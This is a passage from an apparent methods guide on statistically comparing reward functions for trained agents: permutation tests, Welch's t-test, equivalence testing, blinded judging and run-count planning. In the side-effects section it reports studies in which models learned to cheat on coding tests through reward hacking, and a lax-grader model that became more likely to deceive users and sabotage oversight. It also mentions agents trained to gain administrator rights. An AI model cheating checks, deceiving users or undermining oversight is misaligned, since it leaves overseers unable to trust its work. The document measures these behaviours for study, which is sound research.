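If the average distance is 0.30 between A and B agents, 0.26 among A agents and 0.28 among B agents, subtracting the mean of the last two from the first gives 0.03. Reporting only the 0.30 would attribute to the reward a difference that comes mostly from chance. The calculation needs both the A-to-A and B-to-B distances because one reward may produce more varied agents than the other.

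To test whether a difference of 0.03 is more than chance, the experimenter shuffles the labels of whole runs. Eight runs can form two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. Six runs can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so three runs per arm can never give a p-value below 0.1. Shuffling the labels of individual answers would give far smaller p-values, but it would wrongly treat every answer as a separate training run.

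The software that runs the agents can also create distances between them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD between copies of the same model can be quite large because providers use different software. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when the same unmodified model ran on different instances of a server. These effects are another reason to score all the finished agents together.

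### Training a classifier to tell the arms apart

Another way to compare whole behaviour is to train a classifier to predict which arm an answer came from. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random answer from arm A as more A-like than a random answer from arm B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The experimenter has to test the classifier on runs it has never seen. If the classifier is trained on answers from every agent, it may learn to recognise an opening phrase that one agent uses often, which comes from the seed rather than the reward. With four pairs of runs, they can train it on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each pair has been the test pair once.

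A high AUC does not show what the difference is. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe a difference between two models' answers. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores answers to new prompts by how well they fit the description. Pope and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to adopt each of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, with an average AUC of 0.94 on the kind of prompt used to find the description and 0.88 on other kinds.

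One method proposed 135 differences between a Llama model and a version trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. About 108 of them held up on new prompts after correcting for the number of tests. But the method compares only two models at a time. To compare reward functions with it, an experimenter would also have to check each proposed difference on new pairs of training runs.

Differences found this way may be unimportant. A preference for semicolons, for example, can give a high AUC. These methods therefore work best alongside the primary outcome, as a way to find other things to measure.

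### Where to look

Tasks like those in training show whether each arm learned what its reward encouraged, but they may hide the difference between the rewards because both may give the same answer the highest score on most of these tasks. The experimenter should therefore add held-out tasks on which the highest-scoring answer depends on the reward. To find them, the experimenter can sample several answers to each candidate prompt from pilot agents, score the answers with both rewards, and keep the prompts on which the top answers differ. Results on these prompts show that the agents can differ, but they exaggerate how often the agents would differ in ordinary use, so the experimenter should also test ordinary prompts.

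*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents trained with four versions of a reward to gain administrator rights on a Linux system. At their best checkpoints, the agents succeeded in 87% to 90% of held-out tests within 20 rounds of interaction. Two agents reached 90%, but one needed fewer rounds. The agent trained with a bonus based on the number of rounds succeeded within five rounds in 80% of tests, compared with 67% for the agent trained with a bonus based on cost.

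The agents also differed later in training, when success on the held-out tests fell for all four versions but stayed high on the training tasks. After 1,000 updates, held-out success was 75% with the round bonus and 83% without it in one comparison, and 79% with it and 87% without it in another. Agents with this bonus often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that the attacks would work. Each percentage comes from only 100 tests, so a single gap of 8 points could be measurement error, although two gaps in the same direction are somewhat stronger evidence.

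### Equal accuracy, different confidence

Damani and colleagues' two agents had almost the same accuracy on questions like those in training, but they differed greatly in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so an agent that is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence has an error of zero.

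| | Plain reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, same six datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The agent trained on the plain reward apparently claimed to be almost certain of nearly everything. On one dataset it was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always claimed full confidence. On the other datasets, its error also equals its share of wrong answers. The plain reward gave it no reason to state lower confidence, since an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whatever confidence the agent states. Under the other reward, the same answer earns 0.36 on average if the agent states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

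The calibration error of 0.03 partly reflects training success, because the reward with confidence penalises bad calibration directly and the other agent was never trained to state its confidence. The six unfamiliar datasets are a fairer test. The starting model had an error of 0.40 on them. Compared with that, the plain reward made calibration somewhat worse, and the other reward cut the error roughly in half. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the training task could have concluded that the two rewards were interchangeable.

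### Reward hacking and other side effects

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured reward hacking with programming tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so passing the tests is a sign of cheating. It used two models with different character training. After training that rewarded cheating, the models cheated on 52% and 13% of the tasks in one benchmark. After ordinary programming training, they cheated on 0.5% and 6.4%. The ordinary training also used different tasks, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Scores on normal versions of the tasks would not have reliably revealed the cheating, because training that rewarded cheating raised those scores on one benchmark and lowered them on another.

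Side effects can appear outside the training task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that were trained on the same kind of programming tasks, one with a stricter grader. The copy with the laxer grader learned to cheat. It was also substantially more likely to deceive users about its tools and to sabotage oversight, but not to invent facts.

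Averaging side effects into one safety score can hide them. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and found no change in a score that combined seven kinds of behaviour, although self-interested answers had become clearly more common. When Kaplan measured self-interest again with new questions, the apparent effect shrank from about 18 points to 12, as often happens with results picked for being extreme.

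The agents should also be given these tests in every mode people will use. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on data that was 75% harmful. Its share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by only 1.2 points when it reasoned before answering, but by 30.4 points when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. Kaplan changed the training data and not a reward function, but a difference between two rewards could stay hidden in the same way.

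Answer length is worth recording even when nobody expects it to change, because it affects running costs and can distort judges' scores, as explained below.

### Testing the same agent twice

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained robot arms to put a green ball in a basket and tested some of the finished agents twice on the same ten arrangements of balls. Across 12 such repeats, 40 of the 120 placements changed between success and failure. Cowling would have expected 44 changes if every attempt had been an independent draw at the agent's average success rate, so the result for a single placement was mostly luck. An agent's total out of ten differed by two successes on average between the two tests. Cowling concludes that two agents tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

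Repeat tests show how much of the variation between runs comes from the test itself:

observed variance between runs = σ²(run) + σ²(test).

Suppose scores in one arm have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the difference between two tests of the same agent has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That difference includes the noise of both tests, so the noise of one test is 1.4/√2, or about 1 point. Removing it leaves a run-to-run standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so a longer test would hardly help. The opposite was often true of Cowling's robots. For one of the training methods, agents with different seeds differed little more than test noise would explain, so more attempts per agent would have helped more than training more agents.

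Repeating a test also checks the measuring procedure. Kaplan tested each of 40 model configurations twice, and the 95% interval for the difference in self-interest between the two tests excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Several more such cases would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

### Judges who do not know the arm

A scorer who hopes that reward A is better may score its agents more generously when a result is unclear. Cowling scored the robots while knowing which agent was running, and later checked all 1,340 scores against the recordings. The check changed 27 scores, including 16 successes that became failures and 6 failures that became successes, which lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463. Some of these were data-entry errors, so the changes don't prove that Cowling was biased, but a few such errors in one arm could create a difference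 between arms.

To keep scorers from knowing which arm an answer came from, someone who does not do the scoring should replace the run names with random codes, mix the answers from both arms, and withhold the key until the scores are final. An AI judge should also be blinded, since file names or leftover instructions can reveal the arm. If it compares answers side by side, it should see each pair in both orders. Scorers can still recognise the arm when one reward produces a distinctive style, such as frequent bullet points.

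A judge's biases do not cancel in a comparison when the agents differ in the feature the judge is biased about. This limits Kaplan's argument that biases matter little in comparisons because they cancel if they are the same before and after a change. Suppose a judge approves long answers 5 percentage points more often than equally good short ones. If 80% of arm A's answers are long and 30% of arm B's are, the bias alone puts A ahead by 2.5 points.

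An AI judge can be consistent and still biased. Kaplan's AI judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers, but a judge that always favored longer answers would be just as consistent. A better check is to have people label a sample of answers from each arm, without knowing which arm each answer came from, then calculate the judge's error rate for each arm and compare the two.

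## Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence

An experiment with four unpaired runs per arm produces eight scores to analyse. A difference test checks whether these scores are compatible with an effect of zero, and an equivalence test checks whether they rule out an effect as large as the margin. Experimenters can run both tests on the same data, and both can come out positive without contradiction.

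### Welch's t-test

For two arms of unpaired runs, the usual difference test is Welch's t-test. It divides the gap between the arms by its standard error:

t = (mean A − mean B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between runs, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs. The ordinary t-test assumes that both arms vary equally. Welch's test drops this assumption, which is useful because one reward may produce more variable agents than the other. The cost is a lower number of degrees of freedom, which sets how large t must be for a given p-value. With a = s_A²/n_A and b = s_B²/n_B, it is

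(a + b)² / (a²/(n_A − 1) + b²/(n_B − 1)).

For the eight runs from the first section, the gap is 4 points, the standard error is 2.2 and t is 1.79. There are 5.4 degrees of freedom instead of 6, so the p-value rises from 0.12 to 0.13 and the 95% interval widens slightly, to between −1.6 and 9.6 points.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares six tests on simulated scores and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. It recommends Welch's test, although that test's false positive rate was about 10% instead of 5% when one arm's scores were strongly skewed. It suggests a significance threshold of 0.01 when in doubt. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores and is often recommended for data with an unusual distribution, did much worse when only one arm's scores were skewed, and its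 false positive rate rose with the number of runs. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the observed runs with replacement, gave far too many false positives with fewer than 50 runs per arm.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If both rewards produce the same distribution of agents, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and any other division of the runs into two groups was equally likely. The experimenter calculates the gap for every division, and the p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the observed gap. Six of the 35 ways to divide the eight runs into two groups of four give a gap of 4 points or more, so the p-value is 6/35, or 0.17.

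The real division always counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be zero. According to Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, two arms of n runs each allow (2n choose n)/2 distinct results in a two-sided test, which sets the smallest possible p-value:

| Runs per arm | Distinct divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
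| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

When there are too many divisions to list, software draws a random sample of them. If b of m random divisions have a gap at least as large as the real one, many programs report b/m, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the real division too. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact if the random divisions are all distinct and none repeats the real one.

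Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm because theirs produced too many false positives. Their tables suggest that a bug in their program was responsible. With two runs per arm and a true difference of half a standard deviation, their test declared a difference in 30% of simulated experiments. A correct test could never declare a difference with so few runs, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.33. They probably left the actual division of runs between the arms out of the count, which is the mistake Phipson and Smyth describe. When the two distributions are the same, a correctly counted permutation test does not produce too many false positives, even with few runs.

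### The sign-flip test for paired runs

If the choice of reward has no effect, the labels within a pair are interchangeable, so each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flip test recomputes the average difference under every combination of signs. Suppose four pairs differ by 5, 3, 2 and −1 points, an average of 2.25. Of the 16 combinations of signs, four give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 0.25.

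With n pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so a team using a threshold of 0.05 needs at least six pairs. For Wong and Campajola's trading agents, multiplying the rewards by 100 lowered the payoff in all five pairs, with a 95% interval far from zero, but the sign-flip test still gives 0.0625. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, has no such limit because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. Five pairs are too few to check that assumption properly.

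### The equivalence test

A difference test starts from the assumption that Δ is zero, so noisy data leave that assumption standing. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is important. With δ as the margin, its null hypothesis is

|Δ| ≥ δ,

and the data have to refute it. The method comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Schuirmann's version from 1987, two one-sided tests or TOST, is still standard. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply it to training runs. If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

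T₋ = (D + δ)/SE and T₊ = (D − δ)/SE.

A large positive T₋ rules out that reward A is worse by the margin or more, and a large negative T₊ rules out that it is better by the margin or more. Equivalence requires both results, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

For the eight runs and a margin of 3 points, T₋ is 7/2.2, or 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.01. T₊ is 1/2.2, or 0.45, with a p-value of about 0.66. The overall p-value is therefore 0.66. The runs rule out a loss of 3 points from reward A but not a gain of 3 points.

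The 90% confidence interval for Δ gives the same result, because it lies between −δ and δ exactly when both p-values are below 0.05. The level is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side. The risk of falsely declaring equivalence is still about 5%, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin. For the eight runs, the interval is −0.4 to 8.4 points, so they would count as equivalent only with a margin above 8.4 points. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval next to the margin so that readers who would have chosen another margin can draw their own conclusion.

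For paired runs, the calculation uses the average difference within pairs, its standard error, and degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus one.

Knopov and Shvai checked the test's error rate on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They repeatedly drew two groups of 2 to 50 classifiers and shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, so that any declaration of equivalence was a mistake. The test wrongly declared equivalence in at most 5.5% of draws in any setting.

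The test can wrongly suggest equivalence when a few runs collapse. Suppose reward B makes one run in ten lose 40 points and otherwise has the same effect as reward A. Δ is then 4 points, which exceeds a margin of 3. But five runs have a 59% chance of including no collapse, in which case the arms may look equivalent. Knopov and Shvai warn about this case and advise looking at every run's score and treating the failure rate as a separate outcome.

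### Counting questions makes false equivalence easy

Suppose an agent trained with reward A scores 60%, an agent trained with reward B scores 59%, and each has answered 10,000 different questions. The 90% interval for the difference, calculated from the questions, is −0.1 to 2.1 points, which fits inside an equivalence margin of 3 points. But two agents trained on the same reward could easily differ by more than 3 points, so this close match may be luck. Treating questions as if they were training runs leads to false claims of equivalence as well as false claims of a difference.

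*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares navigation agents with different architectures and declares them equivalent within one reward unit, based on 200 pooled episodes per architecture. Unless a separately trained agent produced each episode, the test leaves out at least part of the variation from retraining. The paper also calls its margin conservative, but a wide margin makes equivalence easier to declare. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) applies TOST to agents that maximise revenue, with 20 seeds per method.

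### Four possible results

The two tests can give four combinations of results, and all four occur in Knopov and Shvai's comparisons of training methods. Their data come from supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, but the statistical methods are the same. The differences are in percentage points of accuracy, and the equivalence margin is 1 point.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within margin? | Result |
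|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, image classification | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | No | Yes | Equivalent |
| Two learning rates, large language test | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes | Different, but unimportantly so |
| Two learning rates, small language test | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Yes | No | Different |
| Shorter and longer pretraining, small language test | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | No | No | Undecided |

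In the second row, 25 pairs of runs were enough to detect a difference of less than half a point. Someone who reported only the difference test would say that the learning rate matters, but the interval shows that its effect is at most about half a point.

A difference that is distinguishable from zero and fails an equivalence test is not always important. On another language test, the same two learning rates differed by 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. One learning rate is clearly better, but its advantage could be just above or just below the margin. *REACT to NHST* (2023) classifies a difference as unimportant if its interval lies entirely inside the margin, important if the interval lies entirely outside, and undecided if the interval crosses an end of the margin. By this rule, the 9.83-point difference is important and the importance of the 0.84-point difference is undecided.

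### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the difference is small, which a confidence interval does not. It needs a prior, which describes how plausible each difference was before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards. The range of unimportant differences, from −δ to δ, is called the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, uses a region of ±1 percentage point and calculates the probabilities that the difference lies below, inside and above it.

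A Bayesian analysis of the eight runs can use a margin of 3 points and a prior that favours no particular difference, and assume equal variation in both arms. The posterior gives a 66% probability that reward A is better by more than 3 points, 33% that the difference is within 3 points, and 1% that A is worse by more than 3 points. The 66% and the 1% match the p-values of the two one-sided tests, because under this kind of prior the two calculations are nearly the same. The Bayesian version is easier to use in a decision, because a team that knows how bad each outcome would be can weight the outcomes by these probabilities even though the tests are undecided. With so few runs, however, another reasonable prior could change the probabilities considerably, so the team should choose the prior in advance and show the results under more than one.

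The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a yes-or-no rule that accepts equivalence if the 95% highest density interval, the most plausible 95% of the posterior, lies inside the region. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) explains this rule. With a flat prior, the rule is stricter than TOST, which needs only the 90% interval to lie inside the region. Another approach uses a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference inside the region than one outside it.

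Some statisticians have argued that the Bayes factor is better at finding equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations behind this claim after adjusting the methods to have the same rate of false equivalence. The Bayes factor then had no advantage over Kruschke's rule and almost none over standard tests. Keeping the rate of false equivalence at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the setting, whereas researchers commonly use 3 or 10. However, TOST lost power in the smallest samples, where a related test did better. These samples had 50 observations per group, so the simulations do not show how the methods compare with three or five training runs.

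Campbell and Gustafson also point out that an equivalence test is invalid if its margin is defined as a fraction of the observed standard deviation, because the hypothesis then changes with the data.

### Six runs of Why2Speak

Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak* experiment, described in the first section, is small enough to analyse completely. The bonus raised the reward for a correct decision from 1 to 1.3 points if cutting off the agent's written reasoning would have changed that decision. The outcome is the dependence gap, Mendi and Bent's measure of how much the decisions depend on the reasoning.

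| | Accuracy reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 |
| Mean | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| Standard deviation | 0.091 | 0.024 |

Mendi and Bent tested each run's gap over the test items and found p-values from 0.02 to below 0.000001. These tests show that each agent's gap differs from zero, but they don't compare the two rewards. The comparison below is calculated from the published table, and Mendi and Bent don't report it.

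The difference between the means is 0.084 − 0.029, or 0.056 before rounding the means. Its standard error is

√((0.091² + 0.024²)/3) = 0.054.

The difference is about as large as its standard error, so t is 1.02. Nearly all the variation comes from the accuracy arm, which leaves only 2.3 degrees of freedom, and Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.40. Five of the ten ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.50.

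The 95% interval for the difference is −0.15 to 0.27, which contains zero, so there is no evidence of a difference. The 90% interval is −0.09 to 0.20, so equivalence would require a margin above 0.20. With a margin that wide, an agent could lose the starting model's entire dependence gap of 0.126 and still count as unchanged, so the result does not establish equivalence either.

The seeds in both arms are numbered 1 to 3, but the paper does not describe the runs as matched pairs. Pairing them by seed number would give a 90% interval of −0.14 to 0.25 and the same conclusion. The bonus might have made training more consistent, since the standard deviation was about a quarter as large with it, but a standard test for equal variances gives a p-value of about 0.13.

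Mendi and Bent warn about variation between runs, yet they write at one point that the two rewards do not differ in behaviour, which six runs cannot establish.

### A held-out equivalence check

An equivalence test is only as good as the data it uses. Developers who keep adjusting two arms until their scores match on a benchmark will eventually get a match, and a test on the same benchmark will confirm it. A held-out equivalence check guards against this by testing the claim once on material that played no part in the adjustments:

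1. Use development data to settle the training settings, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the evaluation program. Write down the primary outcome, the margin and the number of runs.
2. Set aside prompts that neither arm trains on and that nobody uses to choose a setting. If the agents act in environments, set aside environments as well.
3. Choose an evaluator that supplied no reward and guided no choice. It could be a different judge model, a separately written checker or a new group of people.
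4. Train new runs in both arms with seeds that nobody has used before, and apply the checkpoint rule without looking at the held-out results.
5. Score all the runs together, once, and calculate the 90% interval for Δ.
6. Declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Whatever the result, treat the held-out set as development data from then on.

Equal scores from a judge used in training might only show that both agents have learned to raise its scores equally well. New seeds guard against choosing settings that scored well on the old seeds by chance. Held-out data have often already been used to select models. Knopov and Shvai note that researchers commonly use the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language tests, to choose checkpoints, and that the published records of their language models don't show whether this happened.

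Repeated attempts also raise the risk of falsely claiming equivalence. If the true difference equals the margin, a single attempt results in a finding of equivalence about 5% of the time. A team that makes ten independent attempts and reports the best one has a 40% chance of getting that result at least once.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows why the margin has to be fixed too. It compares the loss (the error in predicting the next token) of language models that route text through their specialised parts in different ways. Five of ten pairs of routing methods were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

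The study also includes a control, a different kind of router that should not count as equivalent. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the other methods, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041 lower. The control fails the equivalence test at margins of 0.02 and 0.03, but it would pass at 0.05, a margin for which the study also reports results. That margin is too wide, because it makes a known, unacceptable difference look equivalent. Experimenters can add the same safeguard to a reward comparison by planting a difference just outside the margin and checking that the procedure does not declare it equivalent.

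### What one test set can show

Even a clean check on one held-out set gives a result for that set only. In the earlier example of agents that differ by 6 points in opposite directions on algebra and geometry, Δ is zero for a source of questions split equally between the two. But a test of 100 questions from this source might contain 60 on algebra. If arm A is the one that is better at algebra, it leads by 1.2 points on that test. More training runs would only make the estimate of this 1.2-point lead more precise.

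Knopov and Shvai write the difference on a particular test set T as

Δ(T) = Δ + d_A(T) − d_B(T),

where d_A(T) and d_B(T) are the advantages that each arm happens to have on that set. If a set is equally easy or hard for both arms, the extra terms cancel. If it suits one arm better, they do not, and the variation between runs gives no hint of the problem because every run faces the same questions.

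One solution is to draw new questions from the same source for every run. Another is to resample the questions as well as the runs when calculating the interval, which widens it to allow for other tests from that source. Resampling is unreliable with very few runs. In simulations where variation between runs dominated, Knopov and Shvai found that intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Neither method helps if the source is unlike the questions that users will ask, a problem that only tests from other sources can reveal.

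The test set also affects how to interpret variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that ordinary image classifiers trained with different seeds have nearly the same true error rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, even when their scores on one test set differ more. Most of the gap between two seeds then comes from which examples are in the test set. This does not hold for unstable training. Fine-tuning one large language model gave accuracies that varied by more than 15 points, and the true error rates varied too. Mao and colleagues' coin-flip runs, some of which finished about 60 points apart, look more like this unstable training.

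### Equivalence on familiar tasks and on new ones

Seeds can also matter when the test data differ systematically from the training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found real differences between runs in this case, even when training was stable. An interval calculated on familiar tasks may therefore be too narrow for unfamiliar ones.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern. Models that differed only in their training seeds performed equally well on held-out data similar to their training data, but differently on stress tests, which change the data in some realistic way. Scores on one stress test were often only weakly related to scores on another, so passing one is poor evidence of passing another. The study covers supervised models. Trained agents call for further caution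 because two rewards can favour the same behaviour on familiar tasks and different behaviour elsewhere. On Gleave and colleagues' grid with a cliff, for example, an equivalence test on the version without slipping could pass with any number of runs, and its conclusion could still be wrong for the slippery version.

A claim of equivalence on new tasks therefore needs its own test on those tasks, with a margin that reflects the harm a difference would do there. A single claim that two rewards are equivalent on all of several tasks requires every interval to fit inside its margin, with the usual 5% threshold for each. Separate claims for each task need a stricter threshold, because every extra test is another chance of a false claim. *Learning from World Feedback* reports three p-values from equivalence tests: 0.003, 0.018 and 0.042. Taken at face value, they support the single claim that all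 three pairs of architectures are equivalent. For three separate claims, a common correction divides 0.05 by three, and only the first p-value is below the resulting threshold of 0.017.

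## How many training runs are needed

The eight runs in the first section and the six *Why2Speak* runs were too few to give conclusive results. Experimenters can lower the risk of an inconclusive result by calculating, before training starts, how many runs they need. For this they need the size of the difference or margin, how much scores vary between runs, and the power they want, usually 80%.

### More questions or more runs

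As the first section explained, more test questions do not reduce the variation between training runs. Call the variance from training σ² and the variance from the choice of questions v. If every run answers its own random sample of questions, the difference between two arms of n runs each has the variance

2(σ² + v)/n.

For an agent that answers a share p of m questions correctly, v is p(1 − p)/m, so a longer test reduces only v. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for agents with 60% accuracy and a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points.

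| Questions per run | 4 runs per arm | 8 runs per arm | 16 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With four runs per arm, increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard error by only 0.1 points, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by more than a point.

Usually all runs answer the same questions. Adding v then overstates the noise, because an unusually hard set lowers every score together. Knopov and Shvai describe 25 language models trained to recognise positive and negative sentences. All 25 models classified the same 82% of the 872 test sentences correctly, so their scores varied much less than the formula for v implies. Adding v to the observed variance would have called for 20 runs per arm, when five were enough. On a shared test set, the observed variance between runs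 already includes all the noise that matters for a comparison on that set. The formulas below use τ² for the total variance of a run's score, which is σ² + v for separate questions and the observed variance for shared ones.

Each run has to repeat every random step that the claim covers. For example, retraining a learned reward model adds variance.

### Detecting a difference

With the usual threshold of 0.05, a test declares a difference when the observed gap is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true difference Δ, and in 80% of experiments it is larger than Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, Δ therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is √(2τ²/n), and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

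n = 2τ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z_power)² / Δ².

Here α is the significance threshold, and the z values are points on the standard normal distribution. In this case they are 1.96 and 0.84, which makes the squared bracket about 7.85.

Verma reports a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points for reinforcement learning on language models. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. These counts assume the standard deviation is known. A t-test has to estimate it, which takes about one more run per arm.

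The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the error from a limited number of test questions, because neither measures how much a new run would differ.

If the two arms vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances replaces 2τ². *Why2Speak* used three runs per arm, with standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.024 and an observed difference of 0.056. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 23 runs per arm, although standard deviations from three runs are very rough.

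In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues used simulated scores to measure the power of several tests. For a difference of one standard deviation, Welch's test had a power of 86% with 20 runs per arm and 12% with three. They recommend about 100 runs for a difference of half a standard deviation, but this seems to be because they tried 50 runs (69% power) and 100 (94%) and nothing in between. The formula gives 63 runs.

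Low power also distorts the differences a study finds. Suppose the true difference and the standard deviation are both 5 points, and each arm has three runs. The observed gap must then be at least about 11 points to be significant, so a typical significant result would exaggerate the true difference at least twofold. Verma's handbook says at one point that a 5-point gain is defensible after three runs, but the table beside this statement calls it only "suggestive", and the simulations support that more cautious wording.

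The formula is for planning and should not be used to judge a finished experiment. With 16 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, an observed gap of 3.6 points is significant, even though the formula gives a larger number of runs for reliably detecting a true difference of that size. Once the runs are complete, the confidence interval shows which true differences fit the data.

### Showing equivalence

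An equivalence test succeeds when the 90% interval lies inside the margin δ, which means that the observed gap has to be at least 1.645 standard errors away from both ends of the margin. If the true difference is zero, the observed gap stays within 1.28 standard errors of zero in 80% of experiments. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives Knopov and Shvai's formula:

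n = 2τ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊power₎/₂)² / δ².

The squared bracket is now 8.56, so showing equivalence takes only about 9% more runs than detecting a difference as large as the margin. If only a loss matters, the experimenter needs a single one-sided test, and the squared bracket falls to 6.18. The table gives the number of runs per arm for a standard deviation of 5 points and 80% power. The last two columns assume a true difference of zero.

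| Difference or margin | Detect a difference | Show equivalence | Rule out a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 points | 44 | 48 | 35 |
| 2 points | 99 | 108 | 78 |
| 1 point | 393 | 429 | 310 |

The company in the earlier example could accept a loss of about 1 point, so with this much variation between runs, it would need to train 620 agents.

Showing equivalence takes many more runs if there is even a small true difference between the rewards. With a margin of 3 points, 48 runs per arm are enough if the true difference is zero, but 78 are needed if it is 1 point and 310 if it is 2 points. An experimenter who expects a small difference should include it when calculating the number of runs.

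### An experiment that could hardly succeed

Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training image models. Each method had two runs, measured by the AUC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The average AUCs were 0.702 and 0.708, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

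The study had almost no chance of showing equivalence. Its run-to-run standard deviation was 0.008, and with two runs per method the standard error was also 0.008. With so few runs, the observed gap must be at least 2.92 standard errors from each end of the margin under the t-distribution. That distance is 0.023, more than twice the margin, so the test would have failed even if the two averages were identical. It could pass only if the runs of each method happened to land unusually close together, making the estimated standard error too small. The test passed in about 3% of simulations with the same variance and no true difference.

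Twelve runs per method would have given 80% power if the two methods were exactly equal. The formula above gives 11, and allowing for the estimated standard deviation adds one. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs would give only 36% power, and 80% would require about 42 runs per method.

The figure of twelve is very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from four runs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the required number could plausibly be from four to more than 400.

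### Estimating the variation between runs

Experimenters can't reuse a standard deviation from another task. Knopov and Shvai compared language models trained with the same recipe on three tasks and found standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 points. For a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 3, 5 and 636 runs per arm, respectively. Reinforcement learning can be even less stable. The final scores in Mao and colleagues' coin-flip experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,800 runs per arm.

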